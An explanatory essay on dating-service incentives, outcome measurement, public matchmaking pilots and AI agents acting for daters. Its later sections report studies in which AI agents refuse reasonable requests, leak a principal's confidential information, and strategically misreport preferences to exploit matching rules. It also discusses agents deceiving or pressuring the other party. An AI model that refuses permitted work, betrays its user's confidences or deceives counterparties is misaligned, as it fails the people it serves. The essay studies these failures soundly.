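| Payment | Happy marriage after a 3-month search | Happy marriage after a 9-month search | Unhappy marriage after a 3-month search | No partner after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 a month | $90 | $270 | $90 | $360 |
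| $15 per first date | $45 | $135 | $45 | $180 |
| $300 in advance | $300 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| $500 on engagement | $500 | $500 | $500 | $0 |

Subscriptions and per-date fees both earn a company the most when a user keeps looking and never finds a partner. A service that charges per date, as Known does, earns nothing from people who only swipe, but it earns more from someone who needs ten first dates than from someone who needs one. A company could exploit this by proposing matches who are just appealing enough for the user to agree to a date.

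A large upfront fee removes the company's reason to delay. Wu and Padmanabhan suggest it for cases where a commission would be impractical, and note that some high-end matchmakers already charge this way. But once Carla has paid, the company also has less reason to try, and it can sell the service to people it has little hope of helping. A long prepaid subscription has similar effects. If it renews automatically, the company can also earn money from people who have found a partner and forgotten to cancel.

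Wu and Padmanabhan think a commission would align incentives better. Some Japanese marriage agencies charge one, a success fee due when a member becomes engaged. It is the only one of the four schemes in the table under which the company earns more if Carla finds someone. But the company earns the same fee whether the marriage is happy or unhappy, so it has an incentive to hurry the match.

Suppose Carla has been seeing a man for three months and has doubts about him. If she gets engaged, the agency earns $500. If she leaves him, the agency has to find her someone else, and she may have only a 40% chance of ever getting engaged through it, so it would earn $200 from her on average. The agency thus gains an average of $300 by talking her out of her doubts, whether or not they are justified. It also has a reason to turn away people who are unlikely to marry. Members can cheat the agency by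 saying they have split up and marrying after they leave.

The agency could collect part of the fee on the couple's third anniversary instead. It would then have less reason to rush Carla, but it would profit if she stayed in a bad marriage until the payment was due.

Public funding, which some Japanese prefectures provide for matchmaking, removes the need to keep subscribers, but officials still have to justify the budget. If the budget depends on registrations, the service can sign up many people and do little for them. If it depends on marriages, the service has the same reason to hurry couples as a private agency, and can also take credit for couples who would have met anyway. A government may also be funding the service because it wants more births, and not every user wants children.

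A company could instead earn a bonus when both partners say, a few years later, that they are glad it introduced them. This would be closest to what Carla hopes for, but the company would have to wait years for its money. It would also have an incentive to survey only the couples it expected to be happy, so someone else would need to choose the couples.

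## Measuring relationships and learning from them

Charging a success fee, or training a recommender on relationships instead of likes, requires finding out how couples are doing. Dating companies rarely have this information, because few introductions lead to a relationship, a relationship takes months or years to develop, and happy couples tend to leave the app.

### How many pairs a test needs

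Suppose a service wants to know whether a new recommender leads to more lasting relationships than the old one. It uses each recommender for a random share of its introductions and compares the results. A common rule for the number of pairs it needs in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them. With this many pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80%.

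| Outcome | Old recommender | New recommender | Pairs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A like | 20% | 24% | About 1,700 |
| A relationship of at least a year | 2.0% | 2.4% | About 21,500 |

Both rows show an improvement of one fifth, but detecting it in the rarer outcome takes more than twelve times as many pairs. Likes also arrive within days, while relationships take over a year.

In the simulation for the Tokyo region, CoupLink's existing recommender produced roughly 950 mutual likes a day. At that rate, a large platform could find 43,000 pairs in about a month and a half. A small service that arranges the dates itself has fewer pairs, but a larger share of them should last. If one first date in ten led to a year-long relationship, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,900 dates in each group. Amata, which arranges 2,000 first dates a month, could cover both groups in four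 months. It would then have to wait another year to see which relationships lasted, and it might replace the recommender it was testing before then.

These figures are also optimistic because the formula treats pairs as independent, while users of a dating app compete for the same people. CoupLink tested its recommender on whole regions for this reason, which requires more data.

Training a recommender on relationship outcomes is harder than testing it on them. At a rate of 2%, 21,500 introductions produce about 430 lasting couples. That may be enough to detect a change in the average, but it is very little data for training a model to predict which combinations of people do well. At a rate of 20%, the same introductions would produce about 4,300 likes almost immediately.

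### Relationships that are still going

To avoid waiting a full year for every couple, a service has to learn from ongoing relationships. Suppose 100 couples met a year ago and another 100 met six months ago. In each group, 40 couples split up within six months. Of the remaining 60 couples who met a year ago, 15 split up later and 45 are still together.

If the software counts only relationships that have already lasted a year, it finds 45 successes among 200 couples, or 22.5%. It treats the 60 newer couples who are still together as failures, so recent introductions look worse than older ones, however good they are.

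Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids this mistake. It calculates the chance of lasting through each period separately. The chance of lasting six months is 120 ÷ 200, or 60%. For a couple who get that far, the chance of lasting another six is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. The chance of lasting a year is therefore 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, twice the first estimate.

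The calculation assumes that couples who stop answering the service's questions are as likely to stay together as those who keep answering. This is doubtful on a dating app, because people tend to leave when they find a partner and come back after they split up.

### Asking people how it went

Hinge introduced a feature called We Met in 2018. After two people have exchanged phone numbers, the app privately asks each of them whether they met and whether the other was the type of person they would like to see again. Hinge uses the answers to improve its recommendations. Because the answers come from people who have met, they can correct a model that keeps recommending people who are appealing in photographs but not in person.

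The answers cover only one meeting, though, and they come only from users who reply. If reply rates differ between two recommenders, the worse one can look better in a test. Suppose 10,000 introductions from an old recommender lead to 200 year-long relationships, and 10,000 from a new one lead to 240. Half the old recommender's couples answer a survey, so the company counts 100. The new recommender's couples delete the app sooner and only 40% answer, so the company counts 96 and wrongly concludes that the new recommender is slightly worse.

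The Aphrodite Project, a free matching service that students at the National University of Singapore started in 2019, may show how many long-term outcomes go unrecorded. *Govt staff dating pilot* (Ang, 2026) reports that the project has matched more than 107,000 people, that about two in five have met their match, and that it has recorded 14 engagements and marriages. If each person had one match, that is about one engagement or marriage for every 3,800 pairs. Marriage Pact's founder says that one in thirty of its matches leads to at least a year of dating. The two figures measure different things, and many students will not marry for years, but some couples may also have married years after they were matched without telling the project.

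A company can adjust for some of this, for example by giving more weight to the answers of young men if few of them reply, but this doesn't work when the decision to reply depends on the relationship itself. A better method is to choose a small number of matched pairs at random and try hard to reach all of them, by phone if necessary, offering the same payment whether or not they are together. With answers from 2,000 random pairs, the company could estimate a success rate of 2% to within about 0.6 percentage points. That would be a fair estimate of how many relationships the service produces, but too rough to detect a rise to 2.4%.

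Such a survey needs permission from both people, preferably obtained when they join. A message about Idris two years after a painful separation could upset Carla, or cause trouble with a new partner who sees it.

### Using early results to estimate late ones

Economists often have the same problem with job training, where the benefits can take a decade to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, proposes combining several early results, called surrogate measures, into a forecast of the long-term result.

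The method needs two sets of data. One covers past couples and includes their early results S, such as whether they had a second date, their characteristics X, and the long-term outcome Y. The other comes from a new experiment in which Y is not yet known. The analyst uses the past couples to estimate

index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

which is the average long-term outcome for couples with those early results and characteristics. The estimated effect of the new recommender is then

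average index with the new recommender − average index with the old one.

Suppose that in the past 10% of pairs who had a second date were together a year later, and none of the others were. The index is then 10% for a pair who had a second date and 0% for every other pair. If 20% of the old recommender's pairs have a second date and 24% of the new one's do, the average index rises from 2.0% to 2.4%. The company can estimate the effect on year-long relationships within a few weeks, using about 1,700 pairs in each group instead of the 21,500 needed to measure those relationships directly.

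The key assumption is that the recommender affects how long a couple lasts only through their early results, so once we know those results and the couple's characteristics, knowing which recommender introduced them would not help to predict that. The link between early results and how long couples last must also be the same in the new experiment as it was among the past couples.

The key assumption can fail in dating. Suppose the new recommender gets its extra second dates by favouring people who are charming on a first date, and gives less weight to whether the two want the same kind of life. Second dates rise to 24%, but only 8% of these pairs are together a year later. The true rate of year-long relationships is then 0.24 × 0.08 = 1.92%, slightly lower than before, even though the index rises by a fifth.

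The danger grows if the company trains the recommender to maximise the index. A recommender can raise second dates by matching better-suited pairs or by recommending charming people, and both count equally towards the index. If charm is easier to predict from a profile, the recommender will mostly learn to recommend charming people, and second dates will predict lasting relationships less well than before.

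In Otani's study of birthdays on the marriage service IBJ, applications often rose while engagements fell, so they would have been a bad surrogate for engagements. Meetings would have been a fairly good surrogate, since most of the drop in engagements came from losses before couples met.

Collecting more early results can help. A company could ask couples after three months whether they have met each other's friends or talked about children, which would help distinguish serious relationships from merely enjoyable ones. It could also test the index on an old experiment whose long-term results are now known. Athey and colleagues did this with a Californian job training programme and found that data from the first year and a half could have predicted its effect on employment over nine years. The method may not work as well for dating, because a second date is much less similar to a marriage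 than early employment is to later employment.

Even a good surrogate index goes out of date. A long exchange of messages takes much less effort from both people when software drafts the messages, so what a company learned about long conversations from couples in 2022 could be wrong for couples in 2026. The company therefore still has to follow some couples for years, although the index reduces how much long-term data it needs.

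### Couples who met online

Michael Rosenfeld, a sociologist at Stanford, and his colleagues found that 39% of American heterosexual couples who met in 2017 did so online. Researchers outside the companies have asked whether couples who met online do better or worse than others.

The best-known favourable result comes from John Cacioppo and colleagues, in *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues* (2013). They surveyed 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012, more than a third of whom had met their spouse online. About 6.0% of the marriages that began online had ended in separation or divorce, compared with 7.7% of the others. Among those still married, satisfaction averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale for people who had met online and 5.48 for the rest.

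eHarmony paid for the study. Cacioppo was one of the company's scientific advisers, and another member of the team had run its research laboratory. Two independent statisticians oversaw the analysis, so the funding is not a good reason to dismiss the numbers, but they are small differences in marriages that were at most about seven years old.

Rosenfeld's *How Couples Meet and Stay Together* surveys followed a national sample of American couples from 2009. He found no clear difference in breakup rates between couples who met online and those who met offline, although heterosexual couples who met online married sooner.

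By contrast, the most recent large study, *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2025), found that people who had met their partner online were less satisfied with their relationships on average and reported less intense love. The study used nationally representative samples from 50 countries. It covered 6,646 people in relationships, 16% of whom had met their partner online, according to ANU Reporter's *Couples who meet online less happy in love study shows*. Earlier research had mixed results, as PsyPost's *Couples who meet offline tend to have more satisfying relationships* notes, and much of it covered only rich Western countries.

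The studies could all be right about the people they surveyed. Most of the marriages in the 2013 study began before Tinder existed, when many dating sites still relied on long profiles. A survey of people in current relationships can also produce a difference where there is none. Suppose half of all new couples rate their happiness 8 out of 10, the other half rate it 4, and the unhappy couples split up within five years, however they met. If the offline couples in a survey met ten years ago, only the happy ones are left, and they average 8. If the online couples met last year, both kinds are still together, and the average is 6. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting separations, as Cacioppo and Rosenfeld did, and by comparing relationships of the same length.

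None of this research tests a matching algorithm. "Online" includes people who met in a game, a chat room or on a social network, and fewer than half of the online couples in the 2013 study had met through a dating site. People who use dating sites also differ from those who don't, for example in age and in how much they want to marry. Even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of the whole service, not only its algorithm. A site that introduced people at random could still help a gay man in a small town meet far more single gay men than he could find nearby.

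To test its matching algorithm, a service would have to use different algorithms for similar groups of users and follow everyone, including those who stay single. If it surveyed only couples, an algorithm that produced ten very happy couples would score higher than one that produced a hundred slightly less happy ones.

### Tokyo's matchmaking service

Governments that run matchmaking services have more reason than dating companies to track whether their users marry. Tokyo Enmusubi, the Tokyo government's service, fully opened in September 2024 and uses AI to suggest partners. Applicants must prove they are legally single and pass an online interview. The Star's *Hundreds of singles find true love using AI matchmaker* (2026) gives figures for June 2026, and earlier figures come from Tokyo Metropolitan Government press conferences (2025, 2026).

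| Date | Applications since launch | Marriages |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | About 28,000 | 106 |
| April 20, 2026 | About 34,000 | 208 |
| June 30, 2026 | About 36,000 | 265 |

At the end of June the service had 16,000 registered members. The 265 couples are 530 people, or about 3% of members and 1.5% of all applicants. Neither percentage is a reliable success rate. Couples who marry presumably leave the service, so current membership is too small a base, and many members had joined too recently to have married. A better measure would be the share of members who marry within, say, two years of joining.

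The city also counts serious relationships, in which two people have stopped accepting new introductions and seeing anyone else. There were 760 by June. This count could be a useful surrogate for marriages, since the government could work out how many of these couples marry and use that to estimate the effect of a change in the algorithm sooner.

None of these figures has a comparison group. Some people in the 265 couples would have married someone else without the service, perhaps just as soon. The roughly 20,000 applicants who did not become members are a poor comparison because people who never finish the paperwork may be less determined to marry.

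Tokyo's population figures can't be used to measure the effect of the city's AI matchmaking service. Sim (2026), in *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies*, reports the city's first rise in births for ten years. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, there were 85,064 births in 2025, up 857 from 2024, and a preliminary 79,481 marriages, up 3,040. The service had recorded 208 marriages in total by April 2026. Even if all of them took place in 2025, and none would have happened without the service, they would account for only 7% of the additional marriages. The service had recorded 106 marriages by the end of October 2025, so it can have contributed very few of the additional births.

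Other public programmes make the AI's effect harder to isolate. Tokyo set aside about 700 million yen for matchmaking in the 2026 fiscal year, more than twice the previous budget. News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking* says the programme includes running events and zoo visits as well as the app. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government is also offering 888 of the app's members trial sessions with marriage agencies, which help them write a profile and in some cases arrange a meeting. If one of these members marries, the marriage may be due to the algorithm, the agency or neither.

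The city could have made the trial sessions an experiment by offering them through a lottery and comparing the winners with the losers. But 888 people would be enough to detect only a very large effect. If 3% of members would marry anyway, the sample-size formula gives about 760 people in each group to detect a doubling to 6%, and about 5,400 in each to detect a rise to 4%.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government says it also gives reward points to couples who marry through the service or its events and whose story appears on the official website. It has raised the award from 5,000 points to 8,888. This probably helps the city find out about marriages, but it doesn't help it find members who separated or who gave up after a year of introductions.

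### Singapore's pilot for public officers

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, began a matchmaking pilot called FirstDate on September 29, 2026, initially for unmarried public officers aged 21 to 35. *GovTech launches dating pilot to match public officers* (Ang, 2026) describes how it works. Participants answer a questionnaire about their interests, habits and values, and the Gale–Shapley algorithm matches each of them with at most one person per round. They see a profile, a compatibility score and a personal note, and have three days to accept. The service shares contact details only if both people accept. Afterwards, participants answer a short survey that includes a question about whether they met.

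GovTech wanted to find out whether fewer matches, with more emphasis on shared values, would lead people to consider each introduction more carefully. Acceptances and meetings are reasonable measures of that, but they would not show whether the algorithm finds suitable partners. Two features of the pilot could raise both measures even if the algorithm matches people poorly. Participants see the compatibility score before they decide, and OkCupid's experiment suggests that a high score can encourage people even when it is false. Matched pairs may also qualify for vouchers if they complete an activity together.

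By October 21, GovTech had raised the age limit for its FirstDate dating pilot to 45, and the first round's results had been out for two weeks. Ang (2026), in *FirstDate dating pilot by GovTech raises age limit to 45*, writes that The Straits Times had asked how many people applied and how many met, but gives no figures. Earlier that month, GovTech had said it had not decided whether to continue beyond the pilot.

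About a third of Singaporean singles would be likely to use FirstDate if they were eligible, according to a survey by the polling company YouGov reported in CNA's *About a third of Singaporean singles likely to use GovTech dating platform* (2026). This shows demand for such a service, but people also sign up for services that do not work.

GovTech could learn more by giving a random half of the participants a partner chosen by the algorithm and the other half a random partner who passes their dealbreakers, after telling everyone it might do this. The Aphrodite Project's 2026 round had 1,916 participants, or at most 958 pairs. A pilot of that size could detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of pairs who meet, which takes about 400 pairs in each group, but it would be far too small to detect a difference in lasting relationships. Kenneth Tan, a psychologist at Singapore Management University,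 expects such a platform to do little more than rule out obvious mismatches and make it easier for plausible partners to meet. The comparison with random partners would test whether it does more.

Singapore has promoted matchmaking since 1984, but more of its people have stayed single, so critics have called the programmes a waste of money. According to a summary by the NUS Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, the economist Kelvin Seah replies that singlehood may have risen for other reasons, such as more women entering the labour market. His point also applies to Tokyo, where other causes may explain most of the rise in marriages.

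### Which outcome should count

A company or government that could measure every outcome would still have to decide which ones matter. Suppose it follows 10,000 introductions from each of two recommenders for three years, with these invented results:

| Result after three years | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Couples still together | 120 | 100 |
| Couples in which both partners are satisfied | 60 | 75 |
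| Separated couples in which both are glad they met | 150 | 260 |
| People who report violence or threats | 9 | 4 |

A service that counts lasting couples, or marriages, would choose Recommender A. Most people who looked at the whole table would probably choose B.

Satisfaction is harder to measure than duration because the service has to ask both partners and do so safely. Someone whose partner reads her phone may not be able to answer truthfully.

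A matchmaking service should set a limit on serious harm and choose only among recommenders that stay within it. If it instead gave each result a score and added them up, enough happy couples could make up for an assault on someone else. Checking the limit is hard because serious harm is rare and many victims never report it. If 0.1% of pairs led to a report, detecting a doubling to 0.2% would take about 24,000 pairs in each group of an experiment. A service therefore can't rely on experiments alone, and needs to investigate individual reports and check who its users are. One member quoted by Tokyo's government said the compulsory documents were a great reassurance.

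The separated couples matter because most relationships end. A measure of duration treats a couple who part on friendly terms after two good years the same as a couple who separate despising each other, also after two years, though the first couple has not failed in the same way. Asking people afterwards whether they are glad they met would distinguish the two cases, but a bad ending can colour the memory of good years, so it would help to ask them during the relationship too.

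A service can let users set their own standard by asking them when they join what they would count as a success, and later whether they got it. A company could then improve its results by attracting users who are easily pleased. Randomly assigning users would keep this from distorting a comparison between two recommenders, but not a comparison between two companies.

A public service also has its own aims. Tan thinks people can trust FirstDate more because the government makes no profit from it. GovTech says the idea came from a staff hackathon and that no other agency commissioned it. Tokyo's service, by contrast, is meant to raise the birth rate. It accepts only people who want to marry, so measuring its success by marriages is fair to its users, but measuring it by births would not be.

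Whoever writes the questionnaire also has some control over which preferences can count. A 30-year-old teacher who signed up for FirstDate told Ang that its question about dealbreakers offered only religion, smoking and diet. He would happily date someone of another religion but would not convert, and none of the options let him say so. If he ticks "religion", the algorithm rules out women he might have married. If he leaves it blank, it may match him with someone who expects him to convert. A survey that measures only whether they met would still record that introduction as a success.

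## AI that acts for one person or for both

If FirstDate had used a conversation instead of a form, the teacher could have explained that he would date someone of another religion but not convert. An AI could then act on what he meant by turning down unsuitable introductions, questioning a possible partner or even writing to her. It would then matter whether the AI acted only for him or also for her. Researchers use the term "principal" for a person on whose behalf an AI acts, so a dating AI can have one principal or two.

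### Three designs

A shared matchmaker is one AI that serves both people. With paired agents, each person has an AI, and the two AIs talk to each other. A one-sided agent works for one person, and the other person has no AI.

| | Shared matchmaker | Paired agents | One-sided agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI knows | What both people have told it | What its user has told it, and what the other agent reveals | What its user has told it, and what the other person reveals |
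| Whom it should answer to | Both people | Its own user | Its own user |
| How it can fail | It favours one person or repeats the other's secrets | It gives away secrets, or the two agents bargain their way to a poor match | It deceives or pressures the other person |

In all three designs, the AI may also serve the interests of the company that runs it. If one company supplies both people's agents and tells each agent to keep its user subscribed, neither person really has an agent of their own.

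Known is a shared matchmaker. Its AI interviews everyone, asking about past relationships and religious views as well as jobs and hobbies, according to Song. A date goes ahead only if both people agree. Overtone, from Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, appears to be another shared matchmaker. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) reported that it would launch in "select locations" later that year and quoted the company's promise of "highly curated introductions". McLeod says Overtone won't have profiles that reduce people to statistics and photographs, or make users juggle several chats. Users who can't browse for themselves would depend heavily on the AI's choice.

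Ditto is a shared matchmaker that makes its forecasts by simulating dates between its users. The simulated people are not paired agents, because Ditto controls both sides and neither simulated person can refuse a question or negotiate for the student it represents.

Edge, the $120-a-month Grindr tier that recommends dates, is harder to classify. Grindr's chief executive, George Arison, told Marketplace that "it serves like a concierge almost for you". Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for a subscription, so most of the people Edge recommends are probably not paying customers. Those who do pay bring in more than 80% of the company's revenue, which gives Grindr a financial reason to have Edge act for the subscriber. The people it recommends can still say no, and there is no public evidence that Edge neglects their interests.

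### Why adding up benefits is not enough

Suppose a shared matchmaker can forecast how good a match would be for each person, on a scale from 0 to 10. It can introduce Carla to Idris or to Paul, and being single is worth 3 to each of them.

| | Carla and Idris | Carla and Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the man | 10 | 6 |
| Value to Carla | 2 | 5 |
| Sum | 12 | 11 |
| Man's gain over being single | 7 | 3 |
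| Carla's gain over being single | −1 | 2 |
| Product of the gains | Ruled out, because Carla loses | 6 |

A matchmaker that maximises the sum would choose Idris, although Carla would be better off alone. Including the man who stays single would add 3 to both totals, so the choice would be the same.

One remedy is to give each person a veto. Carla would refuse Idris, which leaves Paul. Another is to consider only matches that make both people better off and choose the one with the highest product of their gains, called the Nash product. This also selects Paul.

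The two remedies differ if Carla is lonely and being single is worth only 1 to her. She then gains 1 from a match with Idris, so she would not veto him if he were the only man available, though he is still a poor match for her. The Nash product is still higher for Paul (3 × 4 = 12) than for Idris (7 × 1 = 7).

The sum also depends on how people use the scale. If Carla gave higher numbers than the men and doubled all three of her original figures, Idris would total 14 and Paul 16, and the matchmaker would switch to Paul even though nobody's feelings had changed. The Nash product would still rank the matches the same way, because doubling her figures doubles her gain from every match. This is an advantage in dating, where no one can check whether one person's 5 means the same as another's.

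Both remedies depend on information that is hard to get. A veto protects Carla only from what she can foresee, and she might expect a 7 from Idris after reading a flattering summary. Using the Nash product requires forecasts of how each relationship would turn out, and no service has shown that it can make them. A veto is still safer because it lets Carla reject a bad forecast.

### Exaggerating to a shared AI

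Even a fair rule can go wrong if people mislead the AI about what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. An assistance game models an AI that tries to help a person without knowing at first what they want, and learns from what they do. A person who is the only one being helped has good reason to show the AI what they want, but when several people want different things, each may gain by misleading it.

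Suppose a shared AI plans Carla and Paul's first dates. It asks how much of the time they want to spend outdoors, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Carla wants 6 and Paul wants 2, so if both are honest they get 4. But if Carla says 10, the average is 6, exactly what she wants. With N people, the answer that gets her own way is

answer = N × what she wants − the sum of the others' answers,

or 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. If Paul exaggerates too and says 0, they get 5, and the AI has learned only that she likes the outdoors more than he does.

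Fickinger and colleagues derive an equation of this form for a common method of learning from people's behaviour. They show that a manipulator could work out the most effective misleading behaviour quickly, without much computing power. In an earlier paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated a small world in which a person did best by behaving honestly when the other person partly shared their tastes, but not when the two had nothing in common. A matchmaker might therefore get its least reliable information from the pairs whose interests differ most.

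A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that under any rule with more than two possible results and no single person deciding, someone will sometimes have a reason to misreport their preferences. The theorem also covers rules that use chance, except lotteries over rules that each have at most two possible results or let one person decide.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from choices that have consequences of their own. Each person's payoff is then

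β × value of their own choice + value of what the AI later does,

where β is the importance of the person's own choice relative to the AI's. Suppose values are whole numbers up to M. Making a misleading choice costs a person at least β, because they give up something they like more, and it can gain them at most M. If β is larger than M, honesty is always best. A smaller β also helps. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that gave a voter reason to vote strategically fell from a third to a ninth when the vote also had a direct payoff of equal weight.

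This is a reason to learn from the dates people go on rather than from what they tell an interviewer. If Carla pretends to love hiking, she has to spend her Saturdays hiking. But the AI could later choose her husband, who matters far more to her than a few dull Saturdays, so β is small and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Learning from choices can also fail when people are honest, because their first choices don't show how much they value the other options. Suppose Carla values a concert at 0.6, a walk at 0.4 and a cookery class at 0, while Paul values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. She always chooses the concert and he always chooses the class. The walk has the highest total, 0.8, but an AI that sees only their first choices could not identify it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the AI let people choose in turn and reward each person only for options they have not picked before, so that they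 reveal their second and third choices too. A matchmaker could do something similar by asking Carla whom she would choose if her favourite were unavailable.

### Secrets and serving both sides

When one AI matchmaker acts for both people, each tells it things the other would like to know. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that such an AI may have more information than any one of its users, and separates deciding whether to use a piece of information from deciding whether to disclose it. The AI also needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts between users, because without one it may favour whoever words their case most assertively.

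Suppose Idris tells the matchmaker in confidence that he wants something casual, and Carla tells it that she wants to marry. If it introduces them, it either breaks Idris's confidence by telling Carla what he wants or fails Carla by keeping it from her. It can avoid both by not introducing them, which uses what Idris said without disclosing it.

This doesn't work for every secret. Idris may have large debts that wouldn't rule him out but that Carla would want to know about before moving in with him. A written explanation of a match can also reveal more than either person intended. If the matchmaker writes "You have both been through a difficult divorce", Carla learns something that Idris may have wanted to tell her himself. A matchmaker could reduce these problems by explaining before the interview which answers it might repeat, which it would use only for matching, and which it would never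 keep private, such as a threat to harm someone.

Some of the private information is about people who never signed up. When a user describes a past relationship to Known's interviewer, the former partner has no say in what the company stores.

Human agents have the same conflict when they act for both sides of a deal, which lawyers call dual agency. In US common law, agents owe loyalty to the person they represent and generally need the informed consent of both sides to act for both. They must tell each side about the dual role, disclose facts that would reasonably affect each side's judgement, and deal fairly with both. The best-known example is an estate agent who represents both the buyer and the seller of a house. Many US states allow this with consent, and some prohibit it. Where it is allowed, neither side has anyone to bargain for them, and the agent typically may not tell the buyer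 the lowest price the seller would accept or tell the seller the most the buyer would pay.

These rules are a useful model for a shared matchmaker, but they may not bind one, because a company that only introduces people and signs nothing for them may not legally be their agent. Confidentiality also does more harm in dating than in a house sale. To make a sensible decision about Idris, Carla needs to know that he doesn't want a relationship, whereas a house buyer doesn't need to know the seller's lowest price.

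### When everyone has an agent

Paired agents avoid dual agency because each works for one person. But they have to reach an agreement with each other, and language models might do this badly. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared two kinds of market, one where agents negotiated freely and one that used a matching rule.

Each market had five agents that proposed and five that accepted or rejected. The researchers gave every agent its own ranking of the other side and all the other agents' rankings. All agents in a market ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The settings were jobs, high-school places and nursery places, not dating. The researchers used five sets of rankings and ran each combination of model, setting, rankings and rule 100 times.

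In free negotiation, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could make or accept a formal offer at any time. In one version they talked to random partners, and in the other the proposing agents chose whom to contact. Under the matching rules, each proposing agent submitted a ranked list and could misreport its preferences. These rules included deferred acceptance and a rule that had agents pick in random order. A result counted as efficient if no proposing agent could do better without making another proposing agent worse off.

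| Market | Stable results | Efficient results |
|---|---|---|
| Free negotiation, random partners | 60% at most | 46% at most |
| Free negotiation, chosen partners | Mostly below 70% | Mostly below 70% |
| Deferred acceptance | 86% at least | Depends on the rankings |
| Picking in random order | Not guaranteed | 99% at least |

The percentages are for single combinations, so deferred acceptance produced a stable result at least 86% of the time in every combination. Free negotiation sometimes did well too. When agents chose their partners, all the results were stable in a few combinations, and GPT-5.2's results were efficient 88% of the time on average with one set of rankings. But a market designer could not have relied on free negotiation to do well, because its performance changed so much with the rankings.

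The agents also ranked truthfully more often than people did. Under deferred acceptance, where proposers can't gain by lying, 95% of the agents' lists were truthful, compared with about 55% in an experiment with human subjects who had the same rankings. Under a variant that gives up some stability to get proposers better matches, where lying can sometimes help, the figures were 87% and about 70%. When agents picked in random order, 99–100% were truthful, compared with 40–60% of people in other, less comparable experiments.

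This honesty depended on the rule. Under the Boston mechanism, an old method of assigning school places in which early acceptances are final, applicants can often do better by lying. Many agents lied and got better places. Some also named the rule or its best strategy, although the instructions mentioned neither. A dating platform that lets AI agents submit preferences should therefore expect them to exploit any weakness in its rules, even those that most human users would never notice.

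The figures may not carry over to dating. GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the market was described as a job market, although the rankings and rules were identical, so describing it as a dating service might change the model's behaviour again. GPT-5.2 also ran with reasoning switched off, and both companies have since released much stronger models. A real agent would not know everyone's preferences. The definition of efficiency also ignores the preferences of the side that receives proposals. Letting proposers pick in random order scores almost perfectly on this measure, even though it ignores whether the people they pick are interested, which may be acceptable for allocating nursery places but not for dating.

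"Truthful" here means only that an agent passed on the ranking it had received. Carla's agent would count as truthful even if she was wrong about who she would be happy with.

### An agent facing a person

A one-sided agent talks to someone who has no AI to help. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether language models can represent one person in a conversation with another whose interests may conflict. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles telephone disputes for customers.

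In one example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The seller would accept $12,000 but has told the agent not to reveal that or how keen she is to sell. The buyer asks for her lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500 and threatens to leave. The agent accepts and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated".

Each of these mistakes could happen in dating. Suppose Carla tells her agent that she has been lonely and wants children soon. The agent could repeat this to Paul, or hint at it by replying too eagerly. It could agree to meet at his flat because he insists, although she had asked for a public place. It could also treat Carla's own notes as secret and refuse to summarise them for her.

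Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 such situations under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in less than 20% of cases, and one failed in 20% to 50%. The other three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused reasonable requests. The nine better models leaked information in 12% of cases and wrongly refused in 14%. On new situations, leaks rose to 18% and wrongful refusals fell to 9%. The researchers tried careful instructions and extra training, but each method that reduced one kind of mistake increased the other.

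Most of the results were judged by language models other than those tested. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the failure rates may be out of date. The trade-off between protecting Carla's privacy and helping Paul could last longer, because an agent that shares nothing about Carla can't help Paul get to know her.

Total loyalty to one side would also be the wrong aim in dating. Unlike a car seller, who gains if the buyer pays too much, Carla doesn't gain if Paul agrees to a relationship he will regret. Her agent can serve her well and still be honest with him. If he asks whether she wants children soon, it can say that she would prefer to discuss this in person, which protects her privacy without deceiving him.

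Persuasion is harder to limit. An agent that learns from thousands of conversations could find out which compliments or delays make people say yes, while Paul has only his own experience to go on. Hoshino and colleagues describe a negotiation contest in which AI agents with a warm manner reached more agreements and left the other side more satisfied, but got worse terms. A dating agent has no price to negotiate, so warmth doesn't have that drawback. Paul might agree to meet Carla because her agent is charming, then find that she is much more reserved, and the date would still count as a success if her agent's goal is to get dates.

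A shared matchmaker can also be persuasive, and people may trust it more because it is presented as neutral. Known charges a fee for each date, so it has a reason to describe every match favourably. One safeguard would be to require the matchmaker to give the main reason against a match along with the reasons for it.

### Messages that hide who wrote them

People who use AI in dating most commonly use it for help with messages, rather than having an agent run the whole conversation, and the recipient often can't tell that AI was used. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) cites survey evidence that more than a quarter of US singles have used AI in their dating lives. The same evidence suggests that more than half of dating app users think they have chatted with software instead of a person at least once.

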